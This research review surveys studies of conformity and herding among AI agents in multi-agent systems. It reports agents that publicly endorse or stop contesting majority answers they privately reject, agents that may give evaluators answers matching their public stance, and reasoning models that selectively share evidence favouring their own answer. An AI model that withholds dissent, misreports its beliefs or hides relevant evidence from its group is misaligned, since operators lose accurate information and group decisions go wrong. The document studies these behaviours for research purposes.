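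A low reading is even less informative. When a coordinator required all agents to give a particular answer whatever they believed, the reading dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the agents answered alone. Such an order gives an agent no reason to change its mind, but the agent may stop working out its own answer. Llama's reading of 0.03 is therefore not evidence that its agents were persuaded.

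Ni and Zou also tested whether the premise could still influence the answer, by adding its direction to the activations of agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added an unrelated fact. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. Adding the premise's direction had almost no effect in Gemma and none in Llama. These tests were exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the best strength afterwards, but the result for the smaller Qwen model shows fairly clearly that its agents had kept something that could still lead them back to their first answer.

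In open debates without scripted peers, Ni and Zou compared a vote on the agents' stated answers with a vote on the answers their activations favored. In the first round after the agents had heard each other, the vote on stated answers was at least as accurate in every model.

These agents had no reputation at stake, since the prompt described AI agents completing factual statements together and mentioned no grade, ranking or later judgment. They still yielded, and how often they did depended heavily on whether the transcript showed their earlier answers. Qwen3.5-4B yielded on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden, while Llama yielded less often when its answer was hidden. A comparison of agents with and without a reputation at stake could easily mistake the effect of such a format difference for an effect of reputation.

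### Private answers that change without public agreement

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents agreed with the group more in private than in public, the opposite of what would happen if they usually withheld disagreement. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them were adversaries that kept insisting on the same plausible but false answer. After every round, Huang and colleagues asked each of the other agents the question privately, and a separate model judged whether the agent's public message had endorsed the false answer, rejected it or avoided the issue.

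Without adversaries, 0.6% of the agents ended up giving the false answer in private. One adversary raised this to 44.8% and three raised it to 60.5%. With three adversaries, the agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When an agent gave the false answer privately, its public message usually hedged or ignored the claim. Agents that still gave the true answer in private publicly endorsed the false one in only 2.3% of their turns, but they rejected it in only 61.9%. Failing to object can also deprive a group of evidence, even when the agent hasn't agreed with anyone.

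The private question asked agents to draw on both their own knowledge and the discussion, so a false answer might have only summarized what others had said. Huang and colleagues therefore also asked agents which answer they themselves believed, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed false. When asked what the group had concluded, agents in 13.7% of cases said it had settled on the false answer while giving the true one as their own. The agents could evidently tell the two questions apart, which makes it more likely that their private answers had really changed.

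Several design differences may explain why these results are so unlike those of Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues. The junior researcher's role, including its reasons to submit the paper, stayed in the prompt throughout and could have pulled the private answer back to where it started. Huang and colleagues' agents had no assigned view of the question and saw the same false claim repeated every round. They also had no superior to please, so they had no stated reason to agree in public.

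The public channels also differed. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues required a decision label at every turn, whereas Huang and colleagues used an open chat, where agents could ask a question or change the subject. The gap that Huang and colleagues found might narrow if the agents had to vote, but it probably wouldn't disappear, because agents in the same chat often took a position when they privately held the true answer. They rejected the false claim in 61.9% of turns, while agents that privately held the false claim endorsed it in 34.3%.

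Agents that withhold disagreement may also come to believe the majority over time. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, so any later change came after their own message. By the end of the round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim had privately adopted it, compared with 1.8% of those that publicly corrected it. This doesn't show that conceding caused the switch, because the agents that endorsed the claim may already have been less sure of the truth. But a language model's earlier messages are part of the input for its next answer, so an agent that gives way to protect its reputation may soon treat its own concession as a further reason to believe the majority.

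### Inferring a motive from the answers

Ghaffarizadeh et al. and Bito et al. both changed a stated stake while keeping the facts of the decision the same, and this changed what agents said. These results are good evidence that agents respond to descriptions of evaluation, but weaker evidence of a career concern, because the agents may only have been playing the roles in their prompts, even in their private admissions.

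A real career concern and an imitated one have the same effect on a group when the prompt mentions the stakes, but their effects would differ if an operator graded agents on agreement without telling them. Every agent whose answers changed with the stakes had read about them, so these experiments don't show what effect an unmentioned agreement score has.

Private answers cannot rule out reputational herding. Researchers promised the agents that their peers would not see these answers, but the researchers read them. An agent concerned only about its peers could speak freely in private, but one concerned about the evaluator would have reason to repeat its public answer, which would make its herding indistinguishable from a change of mind.

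## Herding that needs no reputational motive

AI agents can follow one another closely even when nobody grades them or judges their ability. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents recommend songs they had never come across. Agents that could see earlier recommendations tended to repeat them. The experiment adapts Music Lab, a 2006 study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from separate online markets.

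### Parallel worlds

Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models separately on 48 newly generated songs. Each agent received a short persona with favorite genres, chose four songs from a list of titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The researchers ran 17 separate "worlds" for each model, all starting with no recommendations. In one, 1,440 agents chose without any information about each other. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations every song had so far, with the titles in random order. In eight strong-influence worlds, agents also saw these counts, but with the most recommended songs at the top.

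The independent world shows how popular each song is when agents judge alone. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the other worlds departed from it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is a song's share of recommendations in an influenced world and qᵢ is its share in the independent one. For example, if two songs are equally popular when agents judge alone, a 60–40 split under influence gives a divergence of 0.02, and an 80–20 split gives 0.19. They also measured unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between worlds with identical conditions. Unpredictability is high when early luck decides which songs succeed.

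The models' divergence averaged about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios overstate how much more the models' shares shifted, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. In the two-song example, moving three times as far from an even split raises the divergence almost tenfold.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less affected. Other models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence. More capable models generally followed the counts less, even though Ross and colleagues found that such models make more similar trades.

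Early choices also had lasting effects. For all 13 models under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. Human cascades tended to self-correct, with later downloads matching the independent ranking better than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The models showed no such improvement on average under strong influence.

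The comparison with humans is rough, since people listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. The comparison between worlds is much stronger evidence, because every world used the same model, songs and instructions. Hashemi and colleagues offered no reward for conformity or accuracy, so large cascades can form without an agreement score or career concerns.

An agent that must choose four songs from 48 could reasonably use the counts as a guide, because it can learn little about a song's lyrics from the title. Popularity also builds on itself because agents can recommend only the songs they have chosen to read. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents choose 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability both fell, although the main patterns remained. The result looks like statistical herding, but no song is objectively the right choice, so we can't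 tell whether agents gave the counts too much weight.

A simple response to other agents' choices can be enough to explain a cascade. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely a single agent was to share a post after seeing how many of its contacts had shared it. A standard theory of cascades needed only this measurement to predict whether posts would spread through whole networks. The prediction doesn't explain why agents respond as they do, since an agent protecting its reputation might also share more readily when more of its contacts have.

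### Traders that ignore the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that AI agents herd less than people. They repeated a 2009 trading experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, replacing its 32 finance professionals with language models.

The traders buy and sell an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader has a private signal of the value that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and past trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. A buyer earns the asset's value minus its price, and a seller earns the reverse. In one version, every trader is informed and the price always equals the asset's expected value given past trades. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches about 84 after two. A trader with a signal of 0 then values the asset at 70 and should sell. Copying earlier trades is never profitable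 on average because the price already reflects the information in them.

The AI agents bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for people. People traded with the majority regardless of their signal in an estimated 5% of decisions, while the AI agents never did. The AI agents ignored their signal in 9% of decisions, but they traded against the majority when they did.

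The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Popularity raises an asset's price in the market, but it doesn't make a song more expensive to choose. Traders receive a signal with a stated accuracy, while song agents have only their impression of a title or lyrics. Traders' payoffs also depend on the asset's true value, whereas the song agents have no payoff and no right answer.

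Prices can't be the whole explanation. Hansen and Lee also ran a version with the price fixed at 50. There, a trader with a bad signal after two purchases is in Carol's position in the earlier code-review example, and should buy anyway. Following the crowd would have been the better choice in about a third of decisions, but the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

The agents' explanations suggest that they often overlooked what past trades implied. In a third version, the price rises slowly because the market maker, who sets it, doesn't know whether traders have any information. After four purchases and one sale, the price was only 62, but a trader with a bad signal should still have valued the asset at 83. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided herding only because it ignored the useful evidence in those trades, valued the asset at 30 based on its own signal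 alone, and sold.

These findings may not apply to current models. Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and some of the results depended on arbitrary labels. When a green signal was good and a red one bad, the agents followed their signals in 99% of decisions. Swapping the colors reduced that share to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents did the opposite of what their signals implied.

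Models can use other people's choices when the task makes clear how informative those choices are. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), nine models received a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, in a task without prices. In the medical version, the clue was a symptom that pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and each adviser was just as reliable. The models chose the diagnosis favored by the combined evidence 94% of the time when its probability was 67%, and every time when its probability was 89%.

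In a legal version where clues and advisers were right only 55% of the time, the models gave advisers more than 1.55 times the weight they deserved and their own clue 0.81 times. At these weights, one adviser outweighs an equally reliable private clue, although the two should cancel out when they disagree. The paper calls this "normative-like," meaning it resembles a wish to fit in. But the procedure includes no reward for fitting in, so the models may have just combined the probabilities badly. Each of the three accuracy levels also had a different story, so the legal setting itself could have affected the weights.

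### Agreement without contact

Agents can also converge before they have seen anyone else's choice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents hired trucks from 20 carriers for 30 days. On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 requests, depending on the market simulated. In the market used to compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three most often chose the same carrier, the cheapest of the highly reliable established ones.

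This is close to what Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding, because the agents reacted similarly to similar information. The choice was sensible for each agent but bad for the group, since one carrier couldn't serve them all. Popular carriers turned loads away and raised their prices, so agents gradually tried others. The three leading carriers' share of requests fell from 79% on the first day to about 42%, well above the 18% expected if agents chose at random. Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect on concentration.

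Ezaki and colleagues also showed agents how popular each carrier had recently been. The estimated effect on the leading carriers' share was −2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to +5, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Popularity counts had a much clearer effect on song recommendations. This may be because agents rely on popularity mainly when they have little other information. The freight agents also knew each carrier's price, capacity and rating, while the song agents had to choose from titles.

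### Confidence and presentation

An agent is more likely to switch to a peer's answer if it already finds that answer plausible. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) measured confidence as the probability that GPT-4o mini assigned to each answer of a multiple-choice question, then showed it one peer's answer. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the answer the model considered least likely. It switched most often when it had little confidence in its own answer and more in the peer's.

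Cho and colleagues calculated what they describe as the confidence an agent perceives in its peer from the probability the model gave the peer's answer before seeing it, so it measures the model's own doubts. An agent that cares only about accuracy should also switch more readily to an answer it already considers plausible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* similarly found that models readily adopted answers close to their own but rarely adopted distant ones, and that ten peers often had no more influence than five.

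The peer's description also affected how often the model changed its answer. On questions that require specialist knowledge, the model switched 55% of the time when the peer was described as an expert in the subject and 48% when the peer's expertise was in another field. Because expertise is a good reason to trust someone, a peer's rank is a better test of social pressure. The model switched only slightly more often for an "employer" than for an "employee" (54% against 52%), and on two sets of opinion questions the employee had more influence.

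The model also switched its answer more often when it read the disagreeing answers first, although the information was identical. This is hard to explain as either statistical or reputational herding. Telling agents to be agreeable or stubborn had almost no effect on how often they changed their answers to factual questions, which was about 55% of the time in both cases.

Agents that switch answers more often don't necessarily agree more often. Cho and colleagues tested agents in groups of five. When they combined the features that most encouraged switching, including reasons for each answer and peers with graduate degrees, agents changed 63% of their answers to factual questions and reached unanimity on 54% of the questions. With the features that least encouraged switching, agents changed only 36% of their answers but reached unanimity on 69% of the questions.

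### Changes that peers did not cause

Agents often change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy answered these questions again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

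When asked to reconsider alone, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the 3,277 answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when they saw only what their peers had chosen. Hao and colleagues call this "strict conformity." It accounts for 960 of the 2,436 changes agents made after seeing peers' answers, so counting every change as conformity would overstate it by a factor of about 2.5.

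The size of this correction depends on the model and the instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On another test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

Another 487 answers changed only after the agents had read their peers' reasoning. This does not show that these changes were persuasion and the other 960 were conformity, because a peer's answer is evidence even without an explanation, and an explanation can have an effect without being good. On questions chosen because GPT-4o was easy to mislead, the model adopted a wrong answer 65% of the time when a peer merely claimed it was correct, and 78% of the time when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the question. The same text lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 24% to 12%. Hao and colleagues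 therefore use their labels to describe patterns of response, not motives.

How agents change their answers gives some support to the idea that they treat peers' answers as evidence. After adjusting for how many peers supported an agent's original answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents that had been wrong adopted the right answer about 33% of the time when at least one peer had it. Agents that had been right switched to a peer's wrong answer about 24% of the time. A desire to match others wouldn't by itself produce this difference, but agents could have that desire and also some ability to recognize a good answer.

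### When the group outweighs its members

A group of agents may settle on an answer that its members did not favor at first, even if none of them is trying to appear competent. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. They gain points if their words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five rounds. The game rewards agreement, but neither word is correct and nobody evaluates the agents' ability.

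Larger groups made more predictable choices. Above a certain size, groups that reached consensus always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Most of these results come from simulations that used the models' measured response probabilities, because running so many live agents would have been too expensive.

A large group's choice could also contradict its members' initial preference. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay," but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay." Models with nearly the same initial preferences sometimes reached different conventions. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents chose "her" over "his," while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents chose "his." A difference between what agents choose alone and what they agree on together is therefore weak evidence that they are withholding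 anything.

Agents can also misjudge what the rest of the group thinks. In the policy discussions simulated by YS, private opposition was 80%, but agents afterward underestimated it by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. An agent that mistakenly believes most others support a policy may take that support as evidence for the policy.

### An experiment that would isolate reputation

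A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only how agents are scored. Suppose an agent must accept or reject a code change and knows that 55% of such changes are sound. Half the reviewers are able and receive signals that are right 80% of the time, while the others receive signals no better than a coin toss, and nobody knows who is able. The agent's signal says the change is sound, but an earlier reviewer honestly followed their own signal and rejected it. The two signals cancel out, so the change is still 55% likely to be sound, and an agent scored on accuracy should accept it.

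The earlier verdict could be visible or hidden. The agent's score could depend on accuracy, on agreement with the earlier verdict, or on an evaluator's judgment of the agent's ability, made after the evaluator learns the truth. This gives six conditions. When the verdict is hidden, accepting is the best choice under all three scoring rules.

When the verdict is visible and the score depends on judged ability, the best choice depends on whether able reviewers see the same signal. If they do, and the evaluator assumes honest reporting, rejecting gives the agent an expected reputation of 0.55, compared with 0.35 for accepting. If all signals are independent, accepting gives 0.47 and rejecting 0.43. The researcher should test both versions, because only blame-sharing predicts that the agent will reject in the first and accept in the second.

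The table shows what each explanation predicts after one earlier rejection, and includes a test with two rejections from reviewers who judged separately. The two rejections lower the probability that the change is sound to about 40%, so an agent that follows the evidence should reject it.

| Score | Earlier verdict | Shared error | Statistical herding | Habit of deferring | Pursuit of the score |
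|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hidden | Same error rate throughout | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Agreement | Hidden | Same error rate throughout | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Judged ability | Hidden | Same error rate throughout | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Accuracy | Visible | Same error rate throughout | Accepts after one rejection, rejects after two | Rejects | Accepts |
| Agreement | Visible | Same error rate throughout | Accepts after one rejection, rejects after two | Rejects | Rejects |
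| Judged ability | Visible | Same error rate throughout | Accepts after one rejection, rejects after two | Rejects | Rejects if able reviewers share a signal, accepts if signals are independent |

An agent that rejects the change when the score rewards agreement, but accepts it when the score depends on judged ability, would be responding to the reward for matching others without working out how matching affects its reputation. An agent that rejects the change in both versions of the ability test may just go along with others whenever someone is judging it.

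No recent preprint appears to have tested AI agents in all six conditions. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* comes closest. It gives agents fixed private signals and shows them others' decisions, but it doesn't vary the score. Bito and colleagues varied the social setting and found that public voting tended to increase conformity in four of six models, but their agents had no evidence about a right answer.

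Agents might not respond to a score that is only described in a prompt. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions when the traders' earnings were worthless and in 95% when each unit was worth a million pounds. If agents behaved the same under all three scores, they might be ignoring the stated rewards. A stronger test would train separate copies of a model under each score and then compare them using a prompt that mentions no score.

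## How withheld dissent changes a group's answer

Agents may go along with their peers to protect their reputation or earn a score for agreement, or because the majority convinces them. Whatever the reason, the group's answer suffers if these agents don't share evidence that the others need. Researchers can measure this loss with a *hidden profile*, a group task whose correct answer becomes clear only when members pool evidence that each holds alone. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design for human groups in 1985.

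### A choice no member can get right alone

In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) have five agents choose between two job candidates. Every finding about a candidate is positive and counts equally, so the better candidate is the one with more findings. All five agents read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also holds three private findings, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. Each agent therefore sees the weaker candidate ahead 4–3 and would vote for that candidate. Together, the agents hold 11 findings for the stronger candidate and 8 for the weaker.

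Adding voters with the same kind of partial evidence would just make the wrong majority larger, so the group can find the right answer only by talking.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents decide whether to evacuate people over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. All four know that both towns are ready to receive people, that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked North Hill's walking trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. North Hill, which also has a road,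 is the right choice. Each private fact means little by itself, so an agent may leave its fact out even if it has no wish to conform.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. Of those 200, they kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. They did not tell the agents that their facts differed. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had every fact. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups, while discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy.

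People find these tasks hard too. On the three handwritten tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts.

### How a correct minority grows or disappears

Mansuri and colleagues model such discussions with a few equations. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and each is right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees the latest statements of several others. If most of them contradict its belief, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. If it does so, it then adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalization rate.

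An agent that states its own belief reconsiders it with probability ρ times the share of visible statements that differ from it. Reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability r. The net correction rate, γ = ρ(2r − 1), is positive when r > 1/2.

Suppose ρ is 1, r is 0.8 and a is 0.5, so γ is 0.6. In a very large group, nearly everyone is wrong and 100 agents are right. If c is 0.3, then 30 of the 100 state the wrong answer, and 15 of those adopt it. The other 70 state the right answer. They see only disagreement, so they all reconsider, and 14 switch to the wrong answer.

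Their 70 statements also make other agents reconsider. If every agent sees q statements, each statement reaches q agents on average. A wrong agent that sees one dissenting statement out of q reconsiders with probability 1/q, so each statement prompts one agent to reconsider, on average. The 70 statements therefore bring 56 agents to the right answer, and the correct minority grows to 100 − 15 − 14 + 56 = 127. If c is 0.7 instead, the minority shrinks to 100 − 35 − 6 + 24 = 83.

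In general, the minority is multiplied each round by

c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r)) + (1 − c)ρr = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The first term counts correct agents that withhold but keep their belief, the second those that speak up and keep it, and the third the agents they convince. The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below the critical rate

c* = γ/(γ + a).

In the example, c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Agents actually respond to statements from the previous round, which slows both growth and decline but doesn't move the threshold. The formula assumes that each agent sees at least three others. If an agent sees only one other, it treats a single correct statement as the majority, and the threshold disappears.

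If agents never internalize, a is zero and c* is 1. An agent that hides the right answer in one round still believes it in the next and may state it then. Withholding therefore delays correction but doesn't destroy correct beliefs, so the correct minority grows unless nobody ever dissents. Mansuri and colleagues conclude that withholding alone does not lock a team into a wrong consensus.

That is true of private beliefs, but the public answer can still stay wrong. Suppose each agent sees three peers, never internalizes, and withholds dissent 90% of the time, with ρ and r as before. By the same equations, the group settles with about 78% of agents privately right but only about 11% saying so, so a vote would give the right answer only if it were secret.

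Withholding does less damage when most agents start out right. As long as γ is positive, a group in which everyone is right stays right at any withholding rate. Above c*, the outcome depends on how many agents were right at the start, so a high withholding rate mainly prevents recovery from a wrong majority.

### Estimating the rates from conversations

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in teams of five, or four on HiddenBench. The agents first answered alone. Then, in each of three rounds, they published an answer and could share one private finding. Mansuri and colleagues also asked each agent separately for its private answer, promising that nobody would see the reply. In most of the hiring tasks, one to three agents had enough findings from the start to see the right answer.

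Mansuri and colleagues estimated c by counting how often an agent stated the majority's answer after its last private answer had differed from the majority it saw. They estimated a by counting how often the agent's private answer in the same round had also moved. Their estimate of γ was the rate at which agents facing dissent switched from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they switched from right to wrong. They then used a Bayesian method that allowed for differences between tasks to find a range of plausible values for c − c*.

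This c counts both agents that hide their disagreement and agents that changed their minds because of new evidence, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents are concealing their views.

Some teams were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, and others got no added instruction. A third group was told that the team valued agreement and that agents should defer to an emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong. The more the instructions favored agreement, the more often agents stated the majority's answer. Teams told to value agreement also gained less from discussion.

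The third instruction also told agents that they were "evaluated on team cohesion as well as on correctness," but nobody scored them on cohesion. Because the same instruction told them to defer, their answers may reflect obedience rather than concern about the evaluation. HiddenBench likewise varies prompts and procedures without rewarding agreement. Scoring agents on agreement would probably raise c. The equations describe the effect of a higher c, but these experiments do not measure how much c would rise.

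On the hiring tasks, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above c*. The same was true on HiddenBench and on MedEInst, a set of medical cases in which one altered finding changes the diagnosis.

On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, the relationship was unclear. Net correction was negative in every setting, so c* was zero and the equations predicted no recovery from a wrong majority. Teams still improved a little. Mansuri and colleagues point out that agents wrote free-text answers to these questions, so the wrong answers often differed instead of forming one large rival group. Documents that agents had shared also stayed visible.

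The results on the other tasks are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear. The rate γ measures how often agents move toward the right answer, which is nearly the same as the gain from discussion, so the two should be related under almost any theory. Estimating the rates on half of the tasks and the gain on the other half preserved the order of the settings, but it doesn't remove this overlap. The equations also underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority, so the distance from c* is more useful for ranking teams than for predicting whether a particular team will recover.

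Mansuri and colleagues also set the withholding rate themselves for four of the models. In one condition, their program published each agent's private answer (c = 0). In another, it published the majority's answer regardless of the agent's own (c = 1), which removed nearly all the gain from discussion. The setup almost guarantees this result, because agents that only repeat the majority's answer cannot overturn it.

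Publishing the private answers, the more informative test, increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, all newer, already gave the same answer in public and in private, so hidden disagreement did not hold their teams back.

Agents also withheld dissent more often when their evidence was weaker. They did so least on HiddenBench, where a private clue rules out one of the options, and most on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral. Similarly, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that each model conformed most on the kinds of tasks it found hardest, as expected if models treat their peers' answers as evidence.

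### Hidden answers and hidden evidence

Mansuri and colleagues found that models that reason before answering state their dissent more often than GPT-4o-mini does. These models' withholding rates were still above c* under all three instructions, because their private answers usually moved to the majority's answer when their public answers did. Turning reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting for Gemini, increased net correction and the gain from discussion in all six models tested, but had no consistent effect on withholding.

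This doesn't show that reasoning makes agents more submissive, because an agent whose public and private answers both change may have found the majority convincing. The estimate of a also depends on how researchers ask for the two answers. When an agent gives both in one reply, its private answer tends to move less, which lowers a and raises c*.

The reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the right one. They used shared evidence better than GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, but less often shared enough of it. GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion.

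In the hiring example, suppose all five agents honestly prefer the weaker candidate, and each shares its one finding in that candidate's favor. Every agent then sees eight findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. The team is unanimous and wrong, although no agent has hidden its answer. If each agent had instead shared one finding for the stronger candidate, every agent would see seven findings for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker.

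An operator who checks only whether an agent's public and private answers match would see nothing wrong in the first case. An agent that shares its evidence and then votes with the majority does less harm than one that withholds its evidence, because the others can still weigh what it found.

Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round to test how much of the problem is missing evidence. On 18 HiddenBench tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, and their accuracy was 46.7% on the three handwritten tasks.

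Agents' answers can still mislead a group that has the right evidence. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) ran HiddenBench with groups of 16 agents. When agents read each other's ordinary messages, seven open models were right only 6–16% of the time. When a program instead gave each agent only the evidence it lacked, accuracy was 76–89%. The newer commercial models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 improved too, by about 60 percentage points across group sizes. All the models ran with reasoning off.

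Siboni and colleagues then added the senders' reasoning and answers back to the same evidence. Accuracy fell from 88% for both models tested to 44% for Qwen3-8B and 54% for Olmo-3-7B. Most agents start out wrong on these tasks, so even honest answers can reinforce a shared mistake, and honesty about their opinions is not enough when agents also need to share what they know.

### When discussion adds nothing to a vote

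On most test questions, every agent sees the same information, so discussion can add less. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a simple vote among five agents with several forms of debate on seven benchmarks. Debate usually beat a single agent but not the vote.

| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate setups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
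| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose an agent's tally is three for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees five answers from agents like itself and adds them to the tally. On average, three of the five are right, which makes the tally six to four, still 60%. Any particular set of answers can raise or lower the agent's belief in the right answer, but the expected change is zero, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

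The theorem describes each agent's belief, so a debate can leave individual accuracy unchanged and still make the vote worse. Agents that have heard one another are more likely to make the same mistakes, so voting corrects fewer of them. On arithmetic problems, the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time before debate. After two rounds in which every agent saw every answer, it was right 76% of the time, no better than a single agent's 81%.

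The result holds only if an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears and right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs move toward the right answer on average if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence tracks correctness. *When Debate Helps* (2026) also found departures from the neutral case that depended on which answers the agents first proposed.

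Hidden profiles violate the theorem's assumptions because messages can contain new facts. In the equations of Mansuri and colleagues, γ is zero when debate corrects agents no more often than it misleads them. The critical rate is then also zero, and a correct minority cannot grow even if every agent speaks honestly. Encouraging dissent helps only when something makes the right answer more persuasive, such as evidence or a checkable argument.

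### When following the majority helps

When most agents start out right, following the majority corrects more mistakes than it causes. Choi and colleagues tried two rules that made Qwen agents follow the majority more. One kept an agent's answer fixed if it matched the previous round's majority, and the other made agents adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, average accuracy was 75.2% with the first rule and 75.8% with the second, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate.

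Conformity therefore undid most of the damage from a long debate, but a vote without any debate was still slightly more accurate, at 76.9%. When Choi and colleagues used an answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, accuracy rose to 82.9%. This suggests that discussion loses much of its potential value when agents give up right answers.

Agents can abandon a right answer even when they all agree on it. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, gave groups of three agents a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In the 543 groups whose members all started with the right answer, scores fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points during discussion.

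When only one agent started out right, average scores improved by 10 to 12 points, but about half of these groups finished below their best member's initial score. Tak and colleagues also found that AI groups followed majorities more often than human groups did and were less likely to bring up a card that only one member had chosen. Following a better majority raised a group's score and following a worse one lowered it.

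A moderate amount of deference may be best. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents check 448 factual claims, combining each agent's judgment with those of its neighbors. They varied the weight on an agent's own judgment from 0 (full deference) to 1 (none). A weight of 0.75 gave the most accurate group decisions in all seven networks and with all three models. When every GPT-4o agent could see all the others, accuracy was 74% at a weight of 0, 85% at 0.75 and 80% at 1. More connections also made agents converge faster, which increased the risk that they would become confidently wrong together. The models are old, and the standard errors may be as large as 9 points, so the consistent advantage of 0.75 is more convincing than any single difference in accuracy.

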